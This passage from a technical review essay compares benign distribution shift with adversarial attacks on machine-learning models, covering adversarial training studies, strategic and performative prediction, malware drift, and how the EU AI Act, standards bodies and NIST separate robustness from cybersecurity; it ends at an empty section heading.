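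Two tests with artificial backgrounds give cleaner evidence. In ImageNet-9, researchers pasted objects onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random class. Nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than the ordinary network of the same size, as did five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. One ResNet-50 trained against strong ℓ2 attacks lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

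In Waterbirds, 95% of the training images show land birds over land or water birds over water. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network to tell the two kinds of bird apart, then measured the gap in accuracy between matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks had a larger gap than ordinary networks, as did six of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The linear model predicts this stronger effect for ℓ2.

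A spurious feature can protect against attacks. In a further experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green, so that tint correlated with class. Networks trained on images with a stronger correlation were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had the same correlation. A model may therefore score well on a security test on data from the original source by relying on a feature that will fail elsewhere.

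### When attack-like changes help instead

In some of these tests, networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks seemed to rely less on backgrounds than ordinary networks did, which the linear model doesn't explain. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) looked for the conditions under which this happens.

Because adversarial training is hard to analyse mathematically, they replaced it with two stages. They fitted a classifier to unaltered data, used it to compute a harmful change to every training case, and fitted a second classifier to the changed cases. They then compared the two classifiers' accuracy on balanced data, in which the spurious feature is no longer correlated with the label. They varied how often the spurious feature agreed with the label in training and how easily each feature separated the two classes.

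Training with small ℓ∞ changes improved accuracy on the balanced data when the spurious feature was only moderately reliable in training. It also helped when the spurious feature was highly reliable, if the core feature separated the classes more easily. When the spurious feature was highly reliable and separated the classes more easily, training with either ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes could make the classifier worse.

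A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the core feature averages 1 in the first class and −1 in the other. The spurious feature has values of the same size but agrees with the label only 70% of the time, so it averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in the first class. An ℓ∞ attack that moves each feature by 0.1 towards the wrong class removes 10% of the core feature's signal but 25% of the spurious one's, so the second classifier learns to rely less on the spurious feature. If the spurious feature's values are twice as large and agree with the label 95% of the time, its average is 1.8. The attack then removes less than 6% of its signal, and the second classifier relies on it more.

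Wang, Pan and Wang confirmed the pattern in experiments, including some with standard adversarial training, but every experiment used synthetic data with two features. In real photographs it is hard to measure how easily a feature separates the classes, so a developer can't yet use these conditions to predict whether adversarial training will help.

### Retraining for a new task

The best evidence that adversarial training produces more useful features comes from transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a network trained on one task to another. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tried this with 12 image classification tasks. They either trained only a new last layer or retrained the whole network.

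When Salman and colleagues kept the network fixed, adversarially trained models did better than ordinary models on 11 of the 12 tasks. Their accuracy was 95.5% against 81.3% on CIFAR-10, 81.1% against 60.1% on CIFAR-100, and 44.1% against 38.7% on aircraft types. On flowers, there was practically no difference. When the researchers retrained the whole network, adversarially trained models still did better on 10 tasks, but mostly by about a percentage point or less.

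The comparison slightly favours adversarial training, because Salman and colleagues picked the best of several training strengths for each task, while ordinary training has no such setting. The best strength differed by a factor of ten between tasks. But this advantage is far too small to explain gaps of 14 and 21 points. The gaps are also surprising because the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on ImageNet itself, and higher ImageNet accuracy usually predicts better transfer.

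These results are compatible with Taori and Moayeri. In transfer learning, the developer has labelled images from the new task, and retraining can reduce the weight on any feature that doesn't help there. Under a benign shift, the model keeps its old weights. Adversarial training may therefore give a hospital a better starting point for building its own model without making another hospital's finished model safer to use unchanged.

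### Does adversarial robustness survive a benign shift?

Accuracy under attack is also a result that can fail to generalise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 models, mostly adversarially trained, on 23 data shifts, including new photographs and synthetic noise, blur and weather. They attacked the shifted images with the same kind of attack the models had faced in training.

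Distribution shift lowered accuracy under attack by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 27 points for ImageNet models. The best CIFAR-10 model in Li, Wang and colleagues' ranking fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, and the model ranked 111th from 43.3% to 25.3%. They stress that stronger models lost more points. But the best model kept 63% of its original figure, compared with 58% for the weaker one, so the best model was still the better choice after the shift.

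Some of this drop occurs because the models make more mistakes on shifted images even without an attack. Results for four CIFAR-10 training methods separate the two effects:

| Training method | Accuracy | Accuracy after shift | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
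| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MSD+REx | 78.0% | 59.9% | 43.3% | 26.2% |

Before the shift, the adversarially trained model stayed correct under attack on 59% of the images it had classified correctly (49.4 out of 83.4). After the shift, this share fell to 47%. The shift therefore weakened the model's protection against attacks as well as its ordinary accuracy.

CARD-Deck and PLAT, leading methods for handling corrupted images, cope well with corruption but give almost no protection against attacks. Robustness to benign shifts therefore doesn't guarantee adversarial robustness. MSD+REx, which combines adversarial training with a method designed for new populations, did worse than adversarial training alone on all four measures. Li, Wang and colleagues still consider such combinations promising, since MSD+REx is only one way to combine the two approaches.

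For most shifts, models' accuracy under attack on the shifted data rose linearly with their accuracy under attack on the original data. Li, Wang and colleagues extended these linear trends to a hypothetical model that no attack could fool on the original data. On shifted CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy under attack would be only 66% for ℓ∞ attacks and 71% for ℓ2 attacks. On shifted ImageNet images, it would be 43%. For fog on ImageNet, ten more points of accuracy under attack on clear images would add only about one point on foggy images. These estimates assume that the trends continue far beyond any existing model, and a new kind of method could break the pattern.

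Someone who certifies or tests a driverless car's vision against attacks in clear weather therefore can't assume that it is equally protected in fog, and an attacker can choose to act when it is foggy.

### Models trained on images and text

The earlier studies mostly tested networks trained on ImageNet alone. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, was trained on 400 million images with text from the internet. It handles many new sources of images well but is still vulnerable to attacks. *R-TPT* (2025) reports that a version of CLIP copes with distribution shifts but is only 0.1% accurate on ImageNet under attack. The paper's method, which adjusts the text prompt for each image when the model is used, raised this accuracy to 47.7%.

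Other developers have fine-tuned CLIP with adversarial training on ImageNet. Wang, Xie and colleagues compared two such versions, FARE and TeCoA, with the original model. The original scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 68.9% on ObjectNet, a test set of household objects. FARE scored 74.5% and 53.4%, and TeCoA scored 80.1% and 47.6%. Testing only on ImageNet would have missed that both versions lost more than 15 points on ObjectNet. Under a stronger attack than either version was trained against, TeCoA's accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet but only 9.7% on ObjectNet, so its protection also carried over poorly.

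Adversarial training may not be the only cause. Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that brief training on ImageNet, which is far narrower than CLIP's original training data, leads to overfitting. Comparing the results with those of CLIP after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet would help to separate the two causes.

Their own model, ΔCLIP, used adversarial training from the start on about a billion images. It scored 74.8% on ImageNet and 63.3% on ObjectNet, falling to 60.0% and 42.9% under attack. A model can therefore have considerable protection against attacks and still do well on new kinds of photographs. But ΔCLIP is larger than the fine-tuned models and learned from different data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the earlier adversarial training.

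Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) evaluated 22 vision-language models in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* and found that the fine-tuned versions of CLIP did worse than standard CLIP on ImageNet-A, where they averaged 34.2%, and on photographs of objects with misleading words attached, where they averaged 31.6%. Neither test is a purely benign shift, because ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that its creators chose because another network had failed on them, and the misleading words were added to cause errors. But the results show that training against small pixel changes can leave a model more exposed to other kinds of attack.

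There is less evidence on other kinds of data. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit for bird recordings. For text, Taori and colleagues cite earlier work by Belinkov and Bisk, who found that robustness carried over only to a limited extent between artificial and naturally occurring changes to single words. That work predates today's large language models, so it is weak evidence about whether training a chatbot to resist jailbreaks also helps it with unfamiliar users or topics.

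## What if people respond to the model without attacking it?

Some changes in the data depend on the model, as most attacks do, but aren't meant to cause errors. For example, a loan applicant may pay off a credit card because a bank's model counts card debt.

Two questions help to sort such cases:

1. Does the change depend on the model? In other words, would people's data or outcomes be different if the developer replaced it?
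2. Does whoever makes the change gain from the model's errors?

Data collected under an old model may not describe the population a new model will be used on if people change their behaviour in response to the model. When someone gains from the model's errors, it makes sense to prepare for the most harmful change they could make, not just a typical one.

### Loan applicants who know the rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies people who alter their own data to get a better decision. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, but if a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could fill the attic with books nobody reads. The paper models this as a game in which an institution publishes its rule, and each applicant then changes their data if acceptance is worth more to them than the effort or expense of the change.

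Suppose a bank lends to everyone with a credit score of at least 600. Applicants can raise their scores by timing when they open accounts, which costs them $10 a point, and each values a loan at $500. Everyone who starts above 550 will reach 600, so the bank will lend to many people it meant to reject. If the bank expects this, it can move the cut-off to 650. Then only applicants who start above 600 will find it worthwhile to reach the cut-off, and the bank will accept almost exactly the people it wanted.

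Under the higher cut-off, applicants who start between 600 and 650 must pay up to $500 to get a loan they already deserved, and those who don't know the trick get no loan. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) criticises the standard model, in which every applicant calculates perfectly, partly because its optimal rules can impose extreme burdens when people don't behave that way.

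*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reports an experiment in which 1,557 people in Kenya used an app that imitated digital lenders, which score applicants by how they use their phones. The app rewarded people it classified as high earners. Participants who saw the scoring formula tended to change their phone use in the right direction, but by very different amounts. Those who didn't see it often didn't get the direction right.

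Applicants respond to the model, but not all of them gain from its errors. Someone who will default gains from being wrongly approved, while a reliable borrower who starts with a score of 620 pays $300 to get a correct decision. Early research on attacks used zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues consider these games a poor fit for their problem, because both sides benefit when a good student gets into a good college.

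### Gaming and improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate two kinds of response by their effect on the true outcome. Gaming changes the prediction but not the outcome, while improvement changes both. If Y is 1 for a borrower who repays and 0 for one who defaults, the improvement that a rule f brings about is

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \text{ after people respond to } f\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y\,]$$

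Suppose that 10% of borrowers with a credit score of 580 default, compared with 5% of those with 620. One applicant games the score, moving from 580 to 620 by timing account openings, and still has a 10% risk of default. Another reaches 620 by paying off debts, which frees money for repayments and lowers the risk to 5%. In the terms used for benign shifts, the second applicant's improvement is covariate shift, because a score of 620 still means a 5% risk. Gaming is concept shift, because it changes the risk associated with a score. If half the people with a score of 620 have gamed it, the default rate at that score rises to 7.5%, and the bank has to refit its model.

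A bank that wants to reward only improvement needs to know what causes repayment. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. This rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but it encourages gaming if good programmers merely contribute more. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering such causal relations.

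Avoiding features that have no effect on the outcome isn't enough. If studying is the easiest way to raise a coding test score, a rule based on that score still leads people to become better programmers, even though the score itself has no effect on their ability.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A model can also change outcomes when nobody adapts their data to it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

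Suppose that 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate. Each percentage point of default that the bank predicts leads it to charge enough extra interest to add half a point to the actual rate. If θ is the prediction, in per cent, refitting gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_t$$

The bank starts by predicting 0 and observes 10. It then predicts 10 and observes 15, predicts 15 and observes 17.5, and so on towards 20. If it predicts 20, it observes 10 + 10 = 20, so refitting changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

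The predictions settle because each refit halves the distance to 20. If each predicted point added a full point to the actual rate, the predictions would rise by 10 at every refit until everyone defaulted. If each predicted point instead removed a full point, perhaps because the bank gave risky borrowers financial advice, the predictions would alternate between 10 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting always settles if

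$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε limits how far the distribution moves when the model changes by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. In the bank's case, ε is 0.5.

Economists discussed such loops long before machine learning. *Performative Prediction*, a 2023 survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, recounts Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that publishing an economic forecast invalidates it. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved that at least one forecast will come true when published if the outcome responds to forecasts without sudden jumps. If the outcome does jump, there may be no such forecast. Suppose every driver takes a road when an app puts the chance of a jam below 50%, and avoids it otherwise. Any forecast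 below 50% then causes a jam and any other forecast keeps the road clear, so the app can't publish an accurate one.

A stable model isn't always the best one. Count each default as 1 and each repayment as 0, and write the predictions as fractions. When the bank predicts 0.2 for everyone, 20% default, and the average squared error is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. When it predicts 0, only 10% default, and the error is 0.1 × 1² = 0.10. For any prediction θ, the actual default rate is p = 0.1 + θ/2 and the error is

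$$p(1-p) + (p-\theta)^2 = 0.10 + 0.3\,\theta$$

so the best prediction is 0. It is 10 points too low, but borrowers who nearly all repay are easier to predict. Refitting would still take the bank away from 0 and back towards 20. (If the outcome were a quantity whose spread stayed constant, 20 would be both stable and best.)

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits a model to the population as it is, from steering, which changes the population so that the model does better. Steering happens to help the borrowers here, but a powerful platform can also steer people towards whatever earns it the most money.

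At the stable point, the bank predicts that 20% of borrowers will default and 20% do, so an accuracy check would find nothing wrong, even though the bank's interest rates have doubled the number of defaults. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines this problem in medicine. If a hospital withholds a treatment from patients predicted to do badly, and they then do badly, the model appears accurate. If the hospital instead gives those patients extra care and they recover, the model appears to rank patients less accurately than before, so a fall in AUROC after a hospital starts using a model can be a sign of benefit.

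### How strongly do people respond?

In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants and found that people presented themselves as more analytical when they thought an AI would assess them. In one study, participants rated how analytically they approach tasks on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI assessor. If an employer required a score above 6, 27% of participants would get the job only under AI assessment. The researchers chose that cut-off as an illustration, and the study didn't measure how well anyone would do the job.

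These participants responded to a belief about AI, not to a particular model's weights. When Goergen and colleagues asked people to think of reasons why an algorithm might also value intuition, the effect reversed. An employer who retrained the model without telling anyone would probably see the same behaviour, whereas an attacker who could read the weights would adjust the attack.

In an online experiment with a real task, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026, *When an AI Judges Your Work*) found that people who knew an AI would judge their work produced more, but the quality was lower for a given quantity. These participants also used more outside tools, including language models, although this didn't appear to explain the difference in quality.

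Software can also respond to a change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment that followed a recommendation system for two months after researchers intervened in it. The system kept learning from the changed data, and in the long run this learning could outweigh and even reverse the intervention's intended effect. A short test that measured only users' first reactions would have missed this.

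Performative effects also make it harder to generalise from a sample. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose developer wants to learn about future users from existing ones, when both groups react to the app's predictions. In the worst case, existing users behave as the app predicts and the wider population does the opposite, so the developer's data make the predictions look more accurate than they are.

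An operator can find out whether predictions affect outcomes by recording every prediction and varying some at random. The bank could offer the lowest interest rate to a few risky borrowers chosen at random, then compare their default rate with that of its other risky borrowers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that past records alone may not reveal the effect if the model always gave the same prediction for the same data. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) develops a test for such effects that also relies on intervening.

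### Spam, fraud and malware

In some fields, the model's data contains both hostile and ordinary changes. For example, malware developers rewrite their phone apps to escape detection, while honest developers change theirs to suit new phones. Only the malware developers gain from the detector's errors, and only their changes are likely to depend on the detector.

Researchers can measure the combined effect by training a detector on older programs and testing it on newer ones. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes two mistakes that invalidate many published results. One is to train on programs newer than some of the test programs, which gives the detector information from the future. The other is to use a test set with an unrealistic share of malware. As with the screening test in the two clinics, the share of alarms that are correct depends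 on how common malware is.

*TESSERACT* (2024) provides a method for avoiding both mistakes and reports that even regularly retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. But time-ordered data show only how malware authors responded to earlier detectors. The developers of a new detector also need to attack it themselves to learn how malware authors might respond to it.

It is hard to tell from the data who caused a change. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) lists several tools that detect unfamiliar programs and explain what is new about them. A program's author may have added the new part to evade the detector or to support a new phone, and the code may be the same in both cases.

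The type of error gives a clue to whether people are attacking a model. Suppose a card company's fraud detector makes more mistakes in December. If it blocks more honest customers, the cause is more likely a change in shopping habits than an attack, because thieves rarely gain from false alarms. If it misses more fraud, either could be the cause.

Features that are difficult or self-defeating to fake help against the hostile part of the change. Hardt and colleagues tested this on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer who removes a link to malware may get past the filter, but the message no longer serves its purpose. Their classifier took into account how much spammers would lose by changing their messages. It outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming, and when the assumed losses were only roughly right.

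### Photographs chosen because a model failed

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that people recognise easily but many image classifiers get wrong. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs of 200 kinds of object, discarded those that ResNet-50 networks got right or nearly right, and picked clear examples from the rest by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the first filter and 80 were in the final set.

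The photographs are natural, but Hendrycks and colleagues used a model to select them. They were looking for errors to expose weaknesses, not to profit from wrong answers. For ResNet-50, the result still resembles an attack with unaltered inputs. A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of the photographs correctly, but that figure doesn't estimate its accuracy on dragonflies in general.

The photographs in ImageNet-A were selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them, and no other network was used in the selection. On standard photographs of the same objects, ordinary classifiers are usually right at least 90% of the time. If their errors were unrelated to ResNet-50's, these classifiers should do nearly as well on ImageNet-A, but DenseNet-121 was right only about 2% of the time. The two networks therefore share many weaknesses.

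The remedies that worked resemble those for benign shifts. Training on a collection about ten times as large raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 11.41%, while adversarial training against small pixel changes lowered it to 1.68%. One newer design reached 28.2%. Taori and colleagues found that among models better than ResNet-50, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, while progress on the other new collections of photographs they tested was much slower. A set chosen to defeat one model may therefore not stay hard for later models.

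### Does the two-way distinction survive?

One mathematical framework can cover all these situations. Let D(f) be the distribution of cases that a model f receives in use. Under a benign shift, D(f) is the same for every f. With loan applicants, D(f) results from how each person responds to f. This is strategic classification, which Perdomo and colleagues show is a special case of performative prediction. Under an attack, D(f) is P\*, the distribution in which every case has moved to its worst permitted position.

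But Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for refitting requires D(f) to change gradually with f. When a weight in a linear model goes from slightly positive to slightly negative, the attacker immediately reverses the change to that input. The guarantee then fails, and collecting old attacks and refitting may never settle. The framework also leaves open how to find D(f), which requires different tools in different cases:

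| Case | Depends on the model? | Gains from its errors? | Useful tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients at a new hospital | No | No | External validation, reweighting, refitting |
| Same sticker on every photograph | No | Yes | Collecting examples and training on them |
| Paying off debts to get a loan | Yes | No | Causal knowledge, checks on default rates |
| Gaming a credit score | Yes | Those who will default | Features that are costly to fake, a cut-off that allows for gaming |
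| Interest rates that cause defaults | Yes | No | Randomised decisions, refitting if it settles |
| Spam, fraud and malware | Partly | Only the offenders | Time-ordered tests and adaptive attacks |
| ImageNet-A | On ResNet-50 | No | More varied data, better designs |
| Pixel changes computed from the weights | Yes | Yes | Adversarial training, adaptive attacks, certificates |

The distinction between benign shifts and attacks works when people neither respond to the model nor try to defeat it, and when they do both. It doesn't work for the cases in between. For example, a bank whose interest rates cause defaults has no opponent, so preparing for the worst case would be wasteful, but it also can't treat its borrowers as a fixed population. It is more useful to ask separately whether people respond to the model and whether they are trying to defeat it, then choose tools to match the answers.

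A population can change partly in response to the model and partly for outside reasons. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses when refitting can keep up with such a population. Suppose a recession adds one percentage point to the bank's basic default rate between refits. With the feedback from interest rates, the actual default rate ends up rising by two points each time, and every prediction is two points too low. The bank would see the same figures if the recession added two points and interest rates had no effect. It could tell these explanations apart only by changing some borrowers' interest rates independently of its predictions.

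## How separately do researchers, standards bodies and laws treat the two?

Generalisability and adversarial robustness belong to fields with different histories, and the European Union's AI Act covers them in different paragraphs of the same article. They are less separate in image recognition research, where several teams now test the same models both on new photographs and against adversarial attacks.

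### Where the fields came from

The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced the term "external validity" in 1957. He wanted to separate the question of whether a treatment had worked on an experiment's participants from the question of which other people and settings the finding held for. In 1963 he and Julian Stanley listed ways a sound experiment can fail to generalise. For example, a questionnaire before the treatment may make participants more responsive to it, so the effect may be weaker in people who never filled one in. Epidemiologists adopted the term and, with statisticians, developed the reweighting methods that Cole and Stuart applied to an HIV trial.

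Adversarial machine learning grew out of spam filtering and computer security. By the early 2000s, spammers were rewriting messages to get past filters that learned from examples. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues modelled this as a game in which each change counts against the spammer and the filter's designer tries to anticipate the changes. Security researchers soon began to classify attacks on learning systems, distinguishing tampering with training data from exploiting a finished model. Interest rose sharply after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make image-recognition networks fail.

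Machine-learning research on benign shift is a third strand. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed covariate shift and proposed weighting each training case by how much more common its inputs are in the new population than in the training data. For the blood-pressure trial, this gives the same weights as the reweighting formula. Machine-learning researchers call them importance weights, so an epidemiologist who searches for "transportability" may never find this research.

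| | Social science and epidemiology | Machine learning on benign shift | Adversarial machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | Study population | Source domain | Clean data |
| Where the result will be used | Target population | Target domain | Inputs altered by an attacker |
| Name for the change | Difference between populations | Distribution shift | Perturbation |
| Usual test | Replication, external validation | Out-of-distribution test set | Adaptive attack |

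The same word can also have several meanings. In the table, "domain" means a source of data, such as one hospital, but in Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness it means the set of changes a model should withstand.

### How separate is the research now?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the two fields cite each other or share authors, which would be the most direct evidence of how separate they are. Reviews of papers and software provide indirect evidence.

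Balendran and colleagues sorted their 274 studies of medical models by what "robustness" meant in each and found eight meanings: robustness to accidental changes to inputs (such as noise or blur), missing data, wrong labels, imbalanced data, the choice of features, the choice of model and training settings, new populations or settings, and attacks. Because one study could cover several models or meanings, they counted 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and meaning. Accidental changes to inputs made up 27% of these.

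Attacks appeared only with deep learning, in about 40 (15%) of its 269 combinations. New populations and altered inputs were the most studied meanings across all types of model. Balendran and colleagues explain that attacks usually have to leave the data looking the same to a person, which suits images better than tables of clinical values. About 90% of the research on attacks used images, and only one study attacked clinical notes.

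These figures show that researchers apply the two ideas to different models, but not whether different people do the work. The same team could test an image model against attacks and a regression model at a new hospital.

The software leans more heavily towards adversarial robustness. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) started with 11 known tools and added 17 of 334 candidates from the code-sharing site GitHub. Most of the 28 tools deal only with attacks, and 13 are designed for deep-learning models. Of the attacks the tools support, 89.1% are evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a trained model.

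However, the search favoured attack tools. Owotogbe and colleagues took their 43 search terms, which included "adversarial attacks" and "PyTorch adversarial", from the descriptions and code of the first 11 tools, most of which generate attacks. The search would probably miss a program for checking a clinical model at new hospitals if its description used terms like "calibration" or "external validation" instead. The count therefore understates how much software exists for benign shifts, although a developer who searches for "robustness" may get equally one-sided results.

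Many of the tools may also be out of date. Only five of the 28 had a code change in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Old software can still work, but a model may pass an attack test only because the tool lacks newer attacks.

Surveys of the research often separate the two as well. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, a 2023 survey of methods for handling distribution shifts, compares its coverage with that of 11 earlier surveys. By its categories, four covered defences against attacks but no methods for biased, incomplete or unfamiliar data, five covered such methods but not attacks, and two covered both. None covered spurious correlations. The comparison is meant to show what the new survey adds, so the choice of earlier surveys may exaggerate the gap.

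### Two paragraphs of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help diagnose disease. *Article 15* requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life.

Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and mentions backup systems as one way to achieve robustness. Providers of systems that keep learning must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The attacks it lists include adversarial examples and the poisoning of training data. Neither paragraph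 sets a minimum level of resilience.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, match Article 15(4) to what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and Article 15(5) to adversarial robustness. A faulty sensor falls under paragraph 4, on robustness, and a tampered one under paragraph 5, on cybersecurity. The paper objects that the AI Act artificially splits the EU's own concept of cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines a cyber threat as any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt a system, which includes accidents.

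Earlier EU policy grouped the two together. In 2019 the Commission's expert group on AI put resilience to attack, accuracy and reliability under one heading, "technical robustness and safety".

The Act's use of "robustness" can confuse engineers as well as lawyers. Testing a model with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, one of the 28 tools, mainly produces evidence about cybersecurity under paragraph 5 and may produce little about robustness under paragraph 4. Nolte and colleagues wrote partly to close this gap between legal and technical language before standards and benchmarks settle what the terms mean.

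Legal and technical writers still distinguish the two in different ways. In its discussion of misuse, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes robustness under Article 15 as a system's ability to keep working as intended when people deliberately try to get around its safeguards, and it covers non-adversarial robustness elsewhere. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) puts data drift, attacks and component failures under one heading, with separate checks for each. To check for drift, for instance, an assessor confirms that the provider monitors changes in the data and evaluates how the system behaves when they occur.

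Some benign shifts don't fit paragraph 4 well either. When the hospital model from the first section moves to a hospital with older patients, the records are correct and the software works as designed, so it is hard to point to an error, fault or inconsistency. The duty to perform consistently, in paragraph 1, fits better. Article 10, on data, also requires providers to take account of the geographical and other settings where they intend a system to be used. The Act's rules on generalisability are therefore spread across several provisions.

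People who adapt to a model without attacking it are also hard to classify. A loan applicant who times account openings to raise a credit score may not be an "unauthorised third party", since the bank invited the application. Paragraph 4 mentions problems that arise from a system's interaction with people, so this behaviour might belong there, even though it resembles an attack. If a bank gives robustness to one team and cybersecurity to another, each could assume that the other is handling such behaviour.

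### Standards from different working groups

The Act leaves the technical details to harmonised standards, which two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing at the Commission's request through a joint committee called JTC 21. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but those that do are presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for these standards, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items.

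The committee first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in a draft called prEN 18229-2, but in July 2026 Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed that draft as "Transparency". Work on two new parts began in August 2026. The German standards institute's project pages, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, list Part 4 as "Accuracy" and Part 5 as "Robustness". Both parts belong to Working Group 4, on foundational and societal aspects.

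Some documents are out of date. DIN's page for Part 2 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary describes transparency. A guide to robustness from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, also directs readers to Part 2. A company that relies on either could wait for the wrong standard.

Working Group 5 is responsible for the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. According to Hallensleben (2025), it works with the telecommunications standards body ETSI, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and the existing CEN-CENELEC committee on cybersecurity. The people who write the rules on attacks therefore have close ties to the security profession.

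Their work is also further along. They submitted a full draft for comment in May 2026, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 15 July as the end of the German consultation. The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is meant to support paragraph 5 of Article 15. It lists measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type of attack. Its section on adversarial testing covers how to choose relevant attacks, how to design the tests and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. These are also parts of the threat model that Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to state.

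Robustness became a separate project only in August, after the German consultation on cybersecurity had ended. The delay matters less now that EU lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now start in December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

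To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced a temporary measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if its consultation result is positive. Any comments then have to wait for the next version of the standard. If the committee uses this route for the cybersecurity standard, a gap that a reviewer spots between the two standards may remain in the first edition.

International standards combine the two topics to some extent, but they cover fewer kinds of model. In *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues expected Part 3 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series to include methods for both attacks and distribution shift. The draft covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, so it doesn't apply to models like the two versions of Epic's sepsis program, which aren't neural networks.

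### The American framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes a similar division in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide it published in January 2023. Under the heading "valid and reliable", the framework uses "robustness" and "generalizability" as alternative names for a system's ability to maintain its performance in a variety of circumstances. It covers adversarial examples and data poisoning under a separate heading, "secure and resilient".

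The two headings overlap. Under the framework, a system is also resilient if it can withstand unexpected changes in its environment, so a new hospital scanner could fall under either heading. Because the framework is voluntary, nobody has to decide which duty a company has broken, so the overlap is less of a problem than it would be in a law.

### Why the separation persists

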